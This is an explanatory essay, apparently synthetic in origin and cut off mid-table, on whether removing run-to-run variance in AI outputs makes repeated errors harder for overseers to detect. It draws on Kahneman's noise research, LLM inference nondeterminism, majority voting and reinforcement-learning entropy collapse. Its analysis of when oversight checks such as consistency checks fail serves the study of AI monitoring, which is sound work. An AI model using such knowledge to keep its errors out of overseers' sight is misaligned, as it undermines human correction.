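# Does removing output variance make systematic AI errors harder for overseers to detect?

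## Noise, bias and what can be seen without the right answer

AI systems often give different answers to the same question. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, builds its output one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so an insurer that feeds the same claim to a model twice may get two different payouts. Differences between outputs on the same input are called run-to-run variance. Organisations mostly dislike it because identical customers should get identical treatment, and engineers have several ways to remove it. A system that always returns the same output for exactly the same input is called deterministic.

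When a deterministic system is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer on every run of an input. This is a repeated error, whereas a variable error appears on only some runs. An overseer, such as a claims manager, a regulator or a second program that checks the first, has to find both kinds. The worry is that repeated errors become harder for overseers to find once outputs stop varying, because answers no longer change from run to run in a way that looks suspicious.

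The statistics behind this worry are much older than language models, and their best-known modern treatment is about people.

### Two kinds of error

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, opens with four teams of five friends at a shooting arcade. Each team shares one rifle, and each friend fires one shot. Team A's shots land close together around the bull's-eye. Team B's are just as close together but well off to one side, perhaps because the rifle's gunsight is bent. Team C's are scattered all over the target, with no lean in any direction. Team D's are both scattered and off to one side.

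Team B has a bias and Team C has noise. In judgment, bias is the average error of a set of judgments, and noise is unwanted variation among judgments that should be identical. Disagreement among film critics isn't noise, because nobody needs them to agree. Bias in this sense need not involve prejudice. A bathroom scale that reads exactly four pounds light every morning is biased but has no noise. Discrimination, the unfair treatment of a group, is a different idea, though it may produce a statistical bias.

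In conversation with Greenberg (2021), in *Beyond cognitive biases*, Kahneman traced the arithmetic that joins the two to the mathematician Gauss:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left side is the average of the squared errors. Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments, roughly their typical distance from their own average. Suppose five assessors value a claim truly worth $100 at $104, $108, $110, $112 and $116. Their average is $110, so the bias is 10. Their distances from that average are 6, 2, 0, 2 and 6, which gives a noise of 4. The formula gives 100 + 16 = 116, which matches the average of the five squared errors.

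If all five assessors follow a rule that makes each of them say $110, noise drops to zero and the mean squared error falls from 116 to 100. The group is more accurate, but its average is still $10 too high, and now every individual estimate is too.

### The back of the target

Someone standing behind the targets can see the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye. Teams C and D are plainly noisy to this observer, but Teams A and B look the same. Kahneman and colleagues generalize that an observer can measure noise without knowing where the target was or how large the bias is. For example, if physicians give different diagnoses for one patient, a researcher can study the disagreement without learning what the patient had.

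Each judgment is the sum of the true value, a shared bias and that judge's own deviation. Subtracting one judgment from another on the same case cancels the true value and the bias, leaving only the difference between the judges' deviations. The average of many judgments is roughly the true value plus the bias, and the two can't be separated using the judgments alone. An average of 110 fits a true value of 100 with a bias of 10 as well as it fits a true value of 110 with no bias. To choose between them, an observer needs a reference answer known to be right independently of the judges.

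This makes disagreement much more informative about error than agreement. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony tells Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. If the doctors agree, they may both be right or both be wrong in the same way. A deterministic system gives the same output every time it is rerun on a case, so its consistency is not evidence that the output is right or wrong.

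The same problem has turned up in AI evaluation, where developers now use one language model as a "judge" to mark the output of another. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, and so knew the correct verdict on every item. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge was wrong 4.72% of the time, almost always because it was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Zhu then computed KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that reflects how strongly the checklist items correlate with one another and needs no reference answers. It was nearly the same for the judge (0.5223) as for a perfect marker (0.5231).

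As Zhu says, the near-match is partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that pushed the coefficient back up. Zhu's simulation is better evidence. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing only the mix of answers moved the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68. A team that had the coefficient but no correct verdicts to compare with the judge's could not have worked out that its judge was lenient, or even that it made mistakes.

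Detecting noise takes less than detecting bias, but it still requires at least two judgments of the same case. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs per item because a single run is not enough to compute an evaluation's noise floor. An overseer who sees only one output per case therefore misses the noise as well as the bias.

### How a noise audit works

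*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a magazine article published five years before the book of the same name, describes a "noise audit" for measuring noise in an organisation. Managers write a few realistic case files. All the professionals in the unit evaluate the same files independently and on the same day, so that they don't hear about the cases from each other, and nobody tells them that the study is about reliability. The auditors then take every pair of professionals and divide the difference between their two figures by the average of the two. Assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 around an average of $800, so that pair scores 50%. The mean over all pairs is the noise index for the case. Nobody needs to know the true value of the case to calculate it.

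Executives at two financial firms expected their professionals' judgments to differ by 5% to 10%. The measured differences averaged 48% among about 70 professionals at one firm and 60% among about 50 at the other. People with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much, by 46% at the first firm and 62% at the second.

The audit that the book made famous took place at an insurance company. Executives there wrote up cases like those their underwriters dealt with every day. Kahneman told Cowen (2018), in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, that these were expensive policies that insured financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters (48, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*) each set premiums for the same cases. Kahneman had asked the executives beforehand how far apart two underwriters would typically be, and the usual answer was 10%.

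strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), citing the book, reports that the median difference between underwriters was 55%. One underwriter might quote $9,500 where a colleague quoted $16,700. Claims adjusters at the same company, who decide payouts, had a median difference of 43%. One senior executive put the annual cost of the underwriting noise in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Kahneman gave the underwriters' figure as 50% to Cowen and 52% to Greenberg, and recalled the adjusters' figure as 58%. The discrepancy matters little for the underwriters, because every version is about five times what the executives expected.

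The audit could not establish whether the company's premiums were too high or too low on average. If all 48 underwriters had quoted $13,100, the audit would have found no disagreement, even if the correct premium were $8,000.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The book divides noise by source, and criminal sentencing is the usual example. In a study Kahneman described to Greenberg, 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average sentence was about seven years, and two judges picked at random would differ by about four years. Some of that difference is level noise, which arises because some judges are harsher overall than others. Some is pattern noise, which arises because judges react differently to particular kinds of case, so that one is especially hard on fraud and another on violence against the elderly. Kahneman considers pattern noise the largest component.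 The rest is occasion noise, which arises because the same judge sentences differently on different days, such as when it is hotter or the judge is in a worse mood.

A single AI model can have only occasion noise, in the form of run-to-run variance. Level and pattern noise are differences between judges, so they disappear when one model handles every case. The model's general harshness becomes the bias of the whole system, and its peculiar reactions to certain kinds of case become repeated errors on those cases. An insurer that replaces 48 underwriters with one model therefore loses most of its visible scatter on the first day, before engineers do anything to reduce run-to-run variance.

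*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared how much scores varied when one judge model rated the same outputs ten times with how much they varied among three different judge models. The standard deviations were 0.043 to 0.054 for the repeated runs, depending on the quality being assessed, and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges, two to four times as large. On faithfulness to the source text, one judge averaged 0.898 and another 0.823, and the gap persisted from sample to sample. This is only three judges on one benchmark, but the direction of the result is consistent with the book's claims about people. Rerunning one judge, however many times, would not have revealed how far its scores were from the others', and comparing the judges does not settle which was closer to the truth.

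Average error can mean an average across many cases or across repeated runs on one case. If a deterministic model overvalues half of all claims by $10 and undervalues the other half by $10, its bias across the whole caseload is zero. But its bias on each claim is $10 in one direction or the other, and it repeats that error on every run. The case-by-case figure matters for catching errors, because an overall average near zero can hide many of them.

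### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for thinking that constant output hides errors needs four things to be true.

1. Overseers can measure noise without reference answers, and cannot measure bias without them.
2. Removing variance leaves bias in place.
3. Overseers rely on variation to know where to look.
4. No other affordable signal replaces it.

Premise 1 is close to a theorem, with the proviso about repeated judgments.

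Premise 2 is exactly true of averaging. In the conversation with Greenberg, Kahneman says that the average of 100 people's judgments has a tenth of the noise of a single judgment and exactly the same bias, though the noise shrinks that much only if the errors are independent. Other ways of removing variance may increase the bias. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a book review in the *Michigan Law Review*, objects that a model trained on noisy human decisions can learn the noise and reproduce it faithfully. Such a model is perfectly consistent, but it has turned the humans' noise into bias. If that is right, premise 2 understates the problem, which strengthens the overall argument.

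Premise 3 is a claim about how people and institutions behave, so mathematics can't settle it, but two of Kahneman's remarks lend it tentative support. He told Frueh (2022), in *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, that underwriters almost never find out whether they set the right premium, yet grow more confident over the years because they notice themselves deciding as they did before. In the conversation with Cowen, he added that people who share a bias become surer of it because others share it. So consistency does seem to make people more confident. These remarks don't show that overseers use a machine's inconsistency as a guide, although some engineers build consistency checks that flag an answer when repeated runs disagree.

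Whether premise 4 holds depends on the line of work. In lending, reference answers are often slow or missing. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues note that a loan officer may wait years to learn how a loan turned out, and almost never learns what became of an applicant the bank rejected. Inspecting the system itself is another possible way to find errors without relying on scatter. Kahneman argued to Greenberg that an algorithm's errors are detectable in principle, since anyone can examine how its makers set it up. Greenberg replied that this works much better for simple formulas than for neural networks with a million or more parameters, whose workings nobody really understands. Present-day language models are in the second group.

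### Which error is the hidden one?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein might find this worry backwards. In their book, noise is the error that everyone overlooks, and "Bias is the star of the show." Kahneman's reason, given in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, is that an observer can detect bias in an individual judgment but can find noise only in a set of them. He told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that if an employer rejects a deserving candidate because she is a woman, people recognise the bias from that one decision. They can point to a cause, and the book calls this "explanatory charisma".

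This is compatible with premise 1, because noticing an error is different from measuring it. To notice noise, somebody has to compare two judgments of the same case, which most organisations never do, but that comparison is also enough to measure the noise. Bias is easy to suspect but hard to measure. The observer in the hiring example also already has a reference answer, namely that the woman should have got the job.

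Kahneman told Nesterak that "bias" means both an average error and a psychological mechanism, and the mechanism is what attracts attention. People know about discrimination, for example, and look out for it. A model that misreads one clause of a claim form in the same way every time is biased in the statistical sense, but its error doesn't fit a familiar story that people look out for.

Kahneman told Frueh that noise in human judgment hides human biases, whereas an algorithm's bias is visible because "there is no noise to hide it". This contradicts the worry that constant output makes errors harder to detect, but the two claims seem to be about different overseers. Noise makes the average error harder to estimate for a tester who has reference answers, so removing it makes the estimate more precise. A tester without reference answers gets no such benefit and loses the only available evidence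 of error.

### Three meanings of "harder to detect"

The claim that consistent output makes errors harder to detect could mean that any given repeated error is less likely to be caught, that a larger share of the remaining errors goes unnoticed, or that a larger number does. One of these can easily be true when another is false, as some invented figures show.

Say a system gives 100 wrong answers in a batch of 1,000 cases, and 60 are repeated errors and 40 are variable ones. The overseer reruns every case and catches 30 of the variable errors because the answers differ between runs. Random spot checks against reference answers catch 6 of the 60 repeated errors, or 10%. Engineers then make the output constant, so the overseer has only the spot checks, which still catch 10%.

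| | Wrong answers | Caught | Unnoticed | Share unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output varies | 100 | 36 | 64 | 64% |
| Output constant, all 40 variable errors now right | 60 | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| Output constant, 20 of the 40 now wrong on every run | 80 | 8 | 72 | 90% |

The share of errors that escape detection rises in both constant versions, but the number that escape falls in one and rises in the other. The chance of catching any one of the original 60 repeated errors is 10% in every row, because rerunning the system didn't reveal those errors even when its output varied.

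For the first meaning to hold, variation on some cases must have been helping the overseer find repeated errors on others. An investigator who looks into a claim with two different payouts might discover a misread clause that affects hundreds of stable ones, or regularly seeing small inconsistencies might keep reviewers alert enough to question answers that never change. If the catch rate for repeated errors fell from 10% to 5% without that help, removing the variance would have made each of them harder to detect. That is a strong form of premise 3, which the algebra of noise and bias neither supports nor refutes. Whether the third meaning holds depends on how many of the variable errors become consistently right answers and how many become consistently wrong ones, which in turn depends on how the engineers removed the variance.

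## Three ways to make an AI's output constant, and what each does to its errors

Engineers who want constant output from a language model can average many outputs, fix the settings so that the model always returns the same output, or train it until it strongly favours one answer. With any of these methods, an overseer who reruns a case may see much the same answer each time. But the methods affect errors differently, partly because they act on different sources of variation.

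### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Each chosen token affects the probabilities for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives "approve" 70% and "reject" 30%, nothing changes at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the software squares both numbers, giving 0.49 and 0.09, and after rescaling "approve" has about 84%. At temperature zero the software takes the most likely token every time.

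Setting the temperature to zero ought to make the output deterministic, but in practice it often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

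The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change a sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. On a server, the order depends mainly on how many users' requests the machine is processing together (the batch size), which varies with traffic. The server would return the same outputs for exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set.

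These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so a change in the third decimal place can switch the ingredient. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) are consistent with this, since numerical variation was significant for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. An overseer can therefore use the variation left at temperature zero to spot near-ties, but a wrong token with a probability of 99% will almost never change.

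*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that output can vary with the number and version of the processors as well as with batch size. It describes how small rounding differences early in a long chain of reasoning can grow into a different final answer. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) used one request at a time, which rules out any effect of other users, and still found that outputs diverged when the server reused stored computations from an earlier prompt.

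### Averaging

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how averaging a model's answers affects its errors. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Each answer gave a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities over ensembles of up to 32 answers and compared ten non-overlapping ensembles of each size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to ensemble size, so an ensemble of 32 had about 1/32 of the variance of a single answer, while bias did not change.

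This matches the algebra and is the cleanest support for the premise that removing variance leaves bias in place. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a practical limit, because a system that acts in the world usually can't undo its first attempt and try 31 more.

Many systems produce a category, such as "approve" or "reject", instead of a number. Engineers then usually take a majority vote, and the arithmetic changes. If each of 15 runs is independently right with probability p, the standard formula, set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), gives the chance that at least 8 are right:

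P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to k = 15

Here C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of 15. With 15 votes, a 60% chance of being right becomes about 79%, and a 40% chance becomes about 21%. With 101 votes, the figures are about 98% and 2%.

Taking the mean of several outputs leaves bias unchanged, but taking a majority vote can increase it. If a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1, then on the question the AI answers correctly 40% of the time, the average error is 0.60 for single answers and 0.79 for majority votes.

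Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for questions with two possible answers. A vote can fail because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because a small sample misses the most common answer. The chance of missing it is at most e^(−2mγ²), where m is the number of votes and γ is the distance between the model's chance of being right and one half, so this chance shrinks quickly with more votes. If the most common answer is wrong, more votes don't correct it, and without reference answers it looks as reliable as a right one.

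The 21% figure assumes that all the wrong votes agree. If the wrong 60% were spread evenly over six answers, the right answer would usually win with its 40%. Voting does most harm when the wrong votes concentrate on one answer. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so wrong majorities are likely to be most common on the questions where an overseer is least able to spot them unaided.

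Voting still leaves some evidence of variation. On the 60% question, two separate 15-vote ballots would disagree about a third of the time, compared with 48% for two single answers. The individual votes are also available, so an insurer that records an 8–7 split next to the decision keeps most of the warning that would be hidden by reporting only the winning answer.

### Freezing

A computer generates random draws with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this removes only the variation from sampling, and that the numerical differences need a separate fix.

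Thinking Machines Lab wrote a set of routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical, but generation was slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the routines and 42 seconds with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

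Even so, *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request for deterministic output slowed a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people used the method mostly for debugging and verification. The slowdown is still shrinking, which makes it a weaker reason not to make output constant. A newer system, *CoRun* (2026), delivers deterministic output with 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant approach.

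The effect of freezing on accuracy depends on which output the engineers freeze. The five assessors described earlier valued a $100 claim at between $104 and $116, with a mean squared error of 116. If the insurer picks one assessor at random and uses that figure forever, the squared error could be as low as 16 or as high as 256, but its expected value is still 116. All the noise has turned into bias. Fixing a language model's seed has the same effect: on average the model is exactly as inaccurate as before, but it now repeats every error.

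Temperature zero is usually a better choice than a random draw, because it picks the model's most likely token at each step. When the answer is a single token, this always gives the most likely answer, as a majority vote over unlimited samples would. With longer answers, temperature zero and a vote can give different results. For example, a model might start down a wrong line of reasoning 40% of the time, and down each of two right ones 30% of the time. The right answer then has a 60% chance overall and would probably win a vote. Temperature zero selects the most likely opening, which is the wrong one, so the model gets the question wrong on every run.

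Joshi and colleagues strongly criticize determinism, but they call exact repeatability extremely valuable for debugging and some audits. Once someone has found an error, an engineer can study it much more easily if it recurs on demand. Their main safety objection is that one deterministic run misses rare but dangerous outputs that would appear over many samples. This is a serious problem if testers make the model deterministic but customers use a version that isn't. If the customers' version is deterministic in the same way, those outputs won't appear for the tested prompt, though they may for a slightly different one.

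### Training

Unlike averaging and freezing, training changes the model's own probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Ordinary training on examples teaches a model the 70/30 split, but reinforcement learning pushes it towards answering "yes" every time, because that earns the highest average score.

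Real models show the same tendency. Researchers track it with entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning and the outputs became more alike. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a common consequence is that the trained model is right more often on a single try but, given many tries, often solves no more problems than the original model, and sometimes fewer. So on some problems, a right answer that the original model occasionally gave has almost disappeared, and a variable error has become a repeated one.

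The model also becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Before training, it generally gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model's confidence would have been less useful to an overseer trying to pick out doubtful answers. Performance can improve without this side effect. When the researchers adjusted the training to hold entropy near its original level, accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept improving and overtook that of the unadjusted run.

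Falling entropy is hard to interpret by itself. According to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), it may mean that training has removed errors, trimmed redundant wording or destroyed useful ways of solving a problem. High diversity doesn't guarantee quality either. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama models kept more varied outputs than Alibaba's Qwen models during training on mathematics, but learned less that carried over to new problems.

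### Training on the majority answer

Reinforcement learning usually relies on reference answers for scoring. When there are none, some researchers use a majority vote instead. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the outputs that match it.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and each round makes it more likely, the model converges on giving that answer every time, whether it is right or wrong. Each round can multiply the odds of the majority answer by at most a fixed factor. If the odds doubled every round, an answer that began at 60% would rise to 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

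In their experiments on a small Qwen model, voting at first worked at least as well as training with real answers. Then the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell. Very small training sets prevented this collapse. Changing other settings only delayed it, to about 1,000 training steps at best. In a related test, which rewarded confidence instead of agreement, the researchers trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases it became more confident in the answer it already preferred, and only three answers changed between right and wrong.

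Average scores can hide the damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked accuracy on individual problems during majority-vote training of three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The overall score still rose because the models became more reliable on problems they could already mostly solve. The weakest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on one mathematics benchmark while getting worse at 53.8% of its problems. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, got worse at only 0.8%. All three models are small by current standards, so the results may be a poor guide to how often a leading model would get worse in this way.

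For an overseer, the most useful part of this study is a warning signal that requires no reference answers. Lin and colleagues measured how often the majority answer to a problem changed between training steps. This "flip rate" rose early, then collapsed as the model settled, before accuracy visibly dropped. In the weakest model, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it collapsed. When they used the flip rate to weaken or skip risky training updates, the share of problems that got worse in that model fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

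That fairly directly supports the premise that overseers use variation to know where to look, at least when the overseer is a program. It also shows why relying on variation is difficult, since the signal faded as the wrong answers became permanent.

To compare the methods, take an invented case in which a model answers 100 questions that it gets right 60% of the time and 100 that it gets right 40% of the time. Each question has two possible one-token answers, and the engineers have removed the numerical differences.

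| Method | Right on the 60% questions | Right on the 40% questions | Do reruns differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single random answers | 60 | 40 | Often |
| Fixed seed | 60 | 40 | Never |
| Temperature zero | 100 | 0 | Never |
| Majority of 15 votes | 79 | 21 | Sometimes |
| Training on the majority answer, taken to its limit | 100 | 0 | Never |

Every row adds up to 100 right answers out of 200. With this even mix, making the output constant changes where the errors fall but not how many there are. Voting, temperature zero and training reduce errors only if the questions the model usually gets right outnumber the ones it usually gets wrong.

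### Counting the errors nobody notices

Even when voting improves accuracy, more errors may go unnoticed. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 40 are repeated and 60 are variable. A consistency check catches 80% of the variable errors, or 48. It misses the other 12 and all 40 repeated ones, so 52 go unnoticed.

The engineers then switch to majority voting, which corrects two thirds of the variable errors. This leaves 20 of them and reduces total errors from 100 to 60. But the announced answers no longer vary, so the check flags none of the 60, and the overseer misses 8 more errors than before the switch.

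Let R be the number of repeated errors, V the number of variable errors, c the share of variable errors that the check catches, and r the share that voting repairs.

Unnoticed before: R + (1 − c)V

Unnoticed after: R + (1 − r)V

The difference is (c − r)V. Unnoticed errors increase only if voting repairs a smaller share of the variable errors than the check would have caught (r < c). The number of repeated errors does not affect the difference, because the check does not catch them and voting does not repair them.

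This condition assumes that the check finds no repeated errors, even indirectly, and that voting removes the check completely. It also assumes that every error matters equally and that catching one is as good as preventing it. Finally, it assumes that voting creates no new errors, which the 40% questions show is optimistic, so r should be the net share repaired. Random spot checks against reference answers don't change the condition, provided that they catch the same share of whatever errors are left.

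Fixing the seed is the worst case because it repairs no errors (r = 0), so all 100 go unnoticed. Voting leaves far fewer errors unnoticed if the overseer keeps the individual votes and checks them. In the example, that check would need to catch only 40% of the 20 remaining variable errors to bring the unnoticed total back to 52.

On questions the model answers correctly 60% of the time, a consistency check catches a larger share of errors than a 15-run vote repairs. Single answers to 100 such questions produce 40 errors, and the vote reduces them to about 21, a net repair of 47%. A consistency check with three extra runs misses a wrong answer only if all three repeat it, which happens about 6% of the time, so it catches 94%. Voting needs about 101 runs to match that. But the check also flags right answers. The four runs would not all agree on about 84% of these questions, and someone who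 can find the right answer would have to settle each of them. An organisation without such people may reasonably prefer the vote.

### Constant, correct and stable under rewording

A deterministic system can be wrong every time, and it can also give different answers to two wordings of the same question. An insurer's model might approve a claim that begins "The storm broke a window and rain ruined the carpet" and reject one that begins "Rain ruined the carpet after the storm broke a window". If it does so on every run, it is deterministic but still wrong about one of them. Joshi and colleagues distinguish "bitwise determinism", where repeated runs match exactly, from "semantic stability", where the answer keeps its meaning when the input changes slightly. They report that models that seem perfectly reliable on a standard wording often fail when the tester paraphrases or reorders it.

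The ensembling experiment by Hägele and colleagues mixed the two kinds of variation. For each sample, they changed both the random seed and the worked examples that came before the question. The variance they measured therefore includes the model's sensitivity to surrounding text, which a fixed seed would not have removed. Averaging over different prompts reduced both kinds of variation.

This remaining sensitivity to wording is useful to an overseer, because rewording a question can expose a disagreement that rerunning it no longer would. But freezing may not give the insurer the equal treatment that made constant output attractive, because two customers with the same loss will rarely describe it in the same words.

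## What happened when consistent formulas replaced human judges

For almost a century, psychologists have compared the predictions of inconsistent human judges with those of perfectly consistent rules. Most of the rules were simple formulas that added up a few facts about a person. These comparisons provide evidence about how accuracy changes when consistent outputs replace variable ones.

### From parole boards to meta-analyses

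Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 studied 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each prisoner. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists, who also made predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

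The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such results into a famous controversy with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert, such as a doctor or a member of an admissions committee, looks over the information and forms an opinion. Statistical, or actuarial, prediction uses a fixed rule derived from recorded outcomes. Meehl found about 20 comparisons, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. Dawes, Faust and Meehl restated the case in the journal *Science* in 1989.

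A much larger review by Grove and colleagues followed in 2000. It covered 136 studies and included any procedure with exactly reproducible predictions, from simple sums to early artificial intelligence. Grove and Meehl, who reported the results before the review was published, counted a difference as decisive if it was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the expert did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. In most studies, the experts had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had extra information. Years of experience made little or no difference to the experts' accuracy.

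Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006 for predictions by mental health practitioners. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. According to Recht, the formula did better in 52% of them, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%.

The comparison is less clear-cut in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor who calls more patients ill will miss fewer diseases but raise more false alarms, so the better method depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

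### Why the formula almost had to win

Recht argues that how Meehl set up the contest made the result nearly inevitable. There are only a few possible outcomes, both sides work from machine-readable data, and the score is an average over many cases. Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical files and 70 of them would complete parole. A rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times, and no method that uses only the file can do better on average. A parole board that predicts success for 80 of them, chosen for reasons unrelated to who would succeed, is right about 62 times.

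The board can beat the rule only if it has information that isn't in the file. Meehl's example was Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will correctly predict that he'll stay home, which a formula without that fact would miss. Meehl accepted this but insisted on checking how often clinicians' exceptions turned out to be right. In the published comparisons, those exceptions have rarely been right often enough to outweigh the clinicians' other mistakes.

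An overseer can't distinguish the rule's 30 wrong predictions from its 70 right ones by looking at the output, because they all come from the same file and the same rule. The board's erratic predictions wouldn't have helped the overseer find errors either, because its moods had nothing to do with which prisoners would fail. Variation helps only if it is greater on the cases that go wrong.

These comparisons also change two things at once. An actuarial formula is more consistent than a psychiatrist, and it may weight each fact more sensibly. To measure the effect of consistency alone, researchers needed a formula that kept the expert's own weights.

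### How to build a model of a judge

A model of a judge is a formula fitted to a person's past judgments and used in that person's place. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes how to make one:

1. Describe each case with the same set of numbers, such as test scores. Psychologists call these numbers cues.
2. Ask the judge for a numerical verdict on every case.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the judge's verdicts.
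4. Apply those weights to new cases without asking the judge.

Suppose the formula that best matches an insurance assessor's valuations is $50, plus 0.8 times the repair estimate, minus $10 for each year of the item's age. Finding and using this formula doesn't require knowing what a claim was really worth. For a three-year-old item with a $100 repair estimate, the assessor might have said $95 on Monday and $104 on Friday, but the formula gives $100 every time.

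The idea predates the computers that made it practical. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, proposed using such formulas to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind", as Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Researchers now call the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the resampling technique that statisticians call bootstrapping.

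Replacing a judge with a model has two opposite effects on accuracy. It removes the random error from boredom, illness and distraction, but it also discards any valid knowledge that a weighted sum can't express, such as the knowledge that one high score matters only when another is low. Goldberg wanted to know which effect was larger.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

The test used data Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 psychiatric patients had each taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire that gave 11 scores. All had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for less severe conditions such as persistent anxiety. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most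 psychotic. Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns in the scores, which should have made it hard to predict with a weighted sum.

Goldberg fitted a model to each psychologist's judgments and measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
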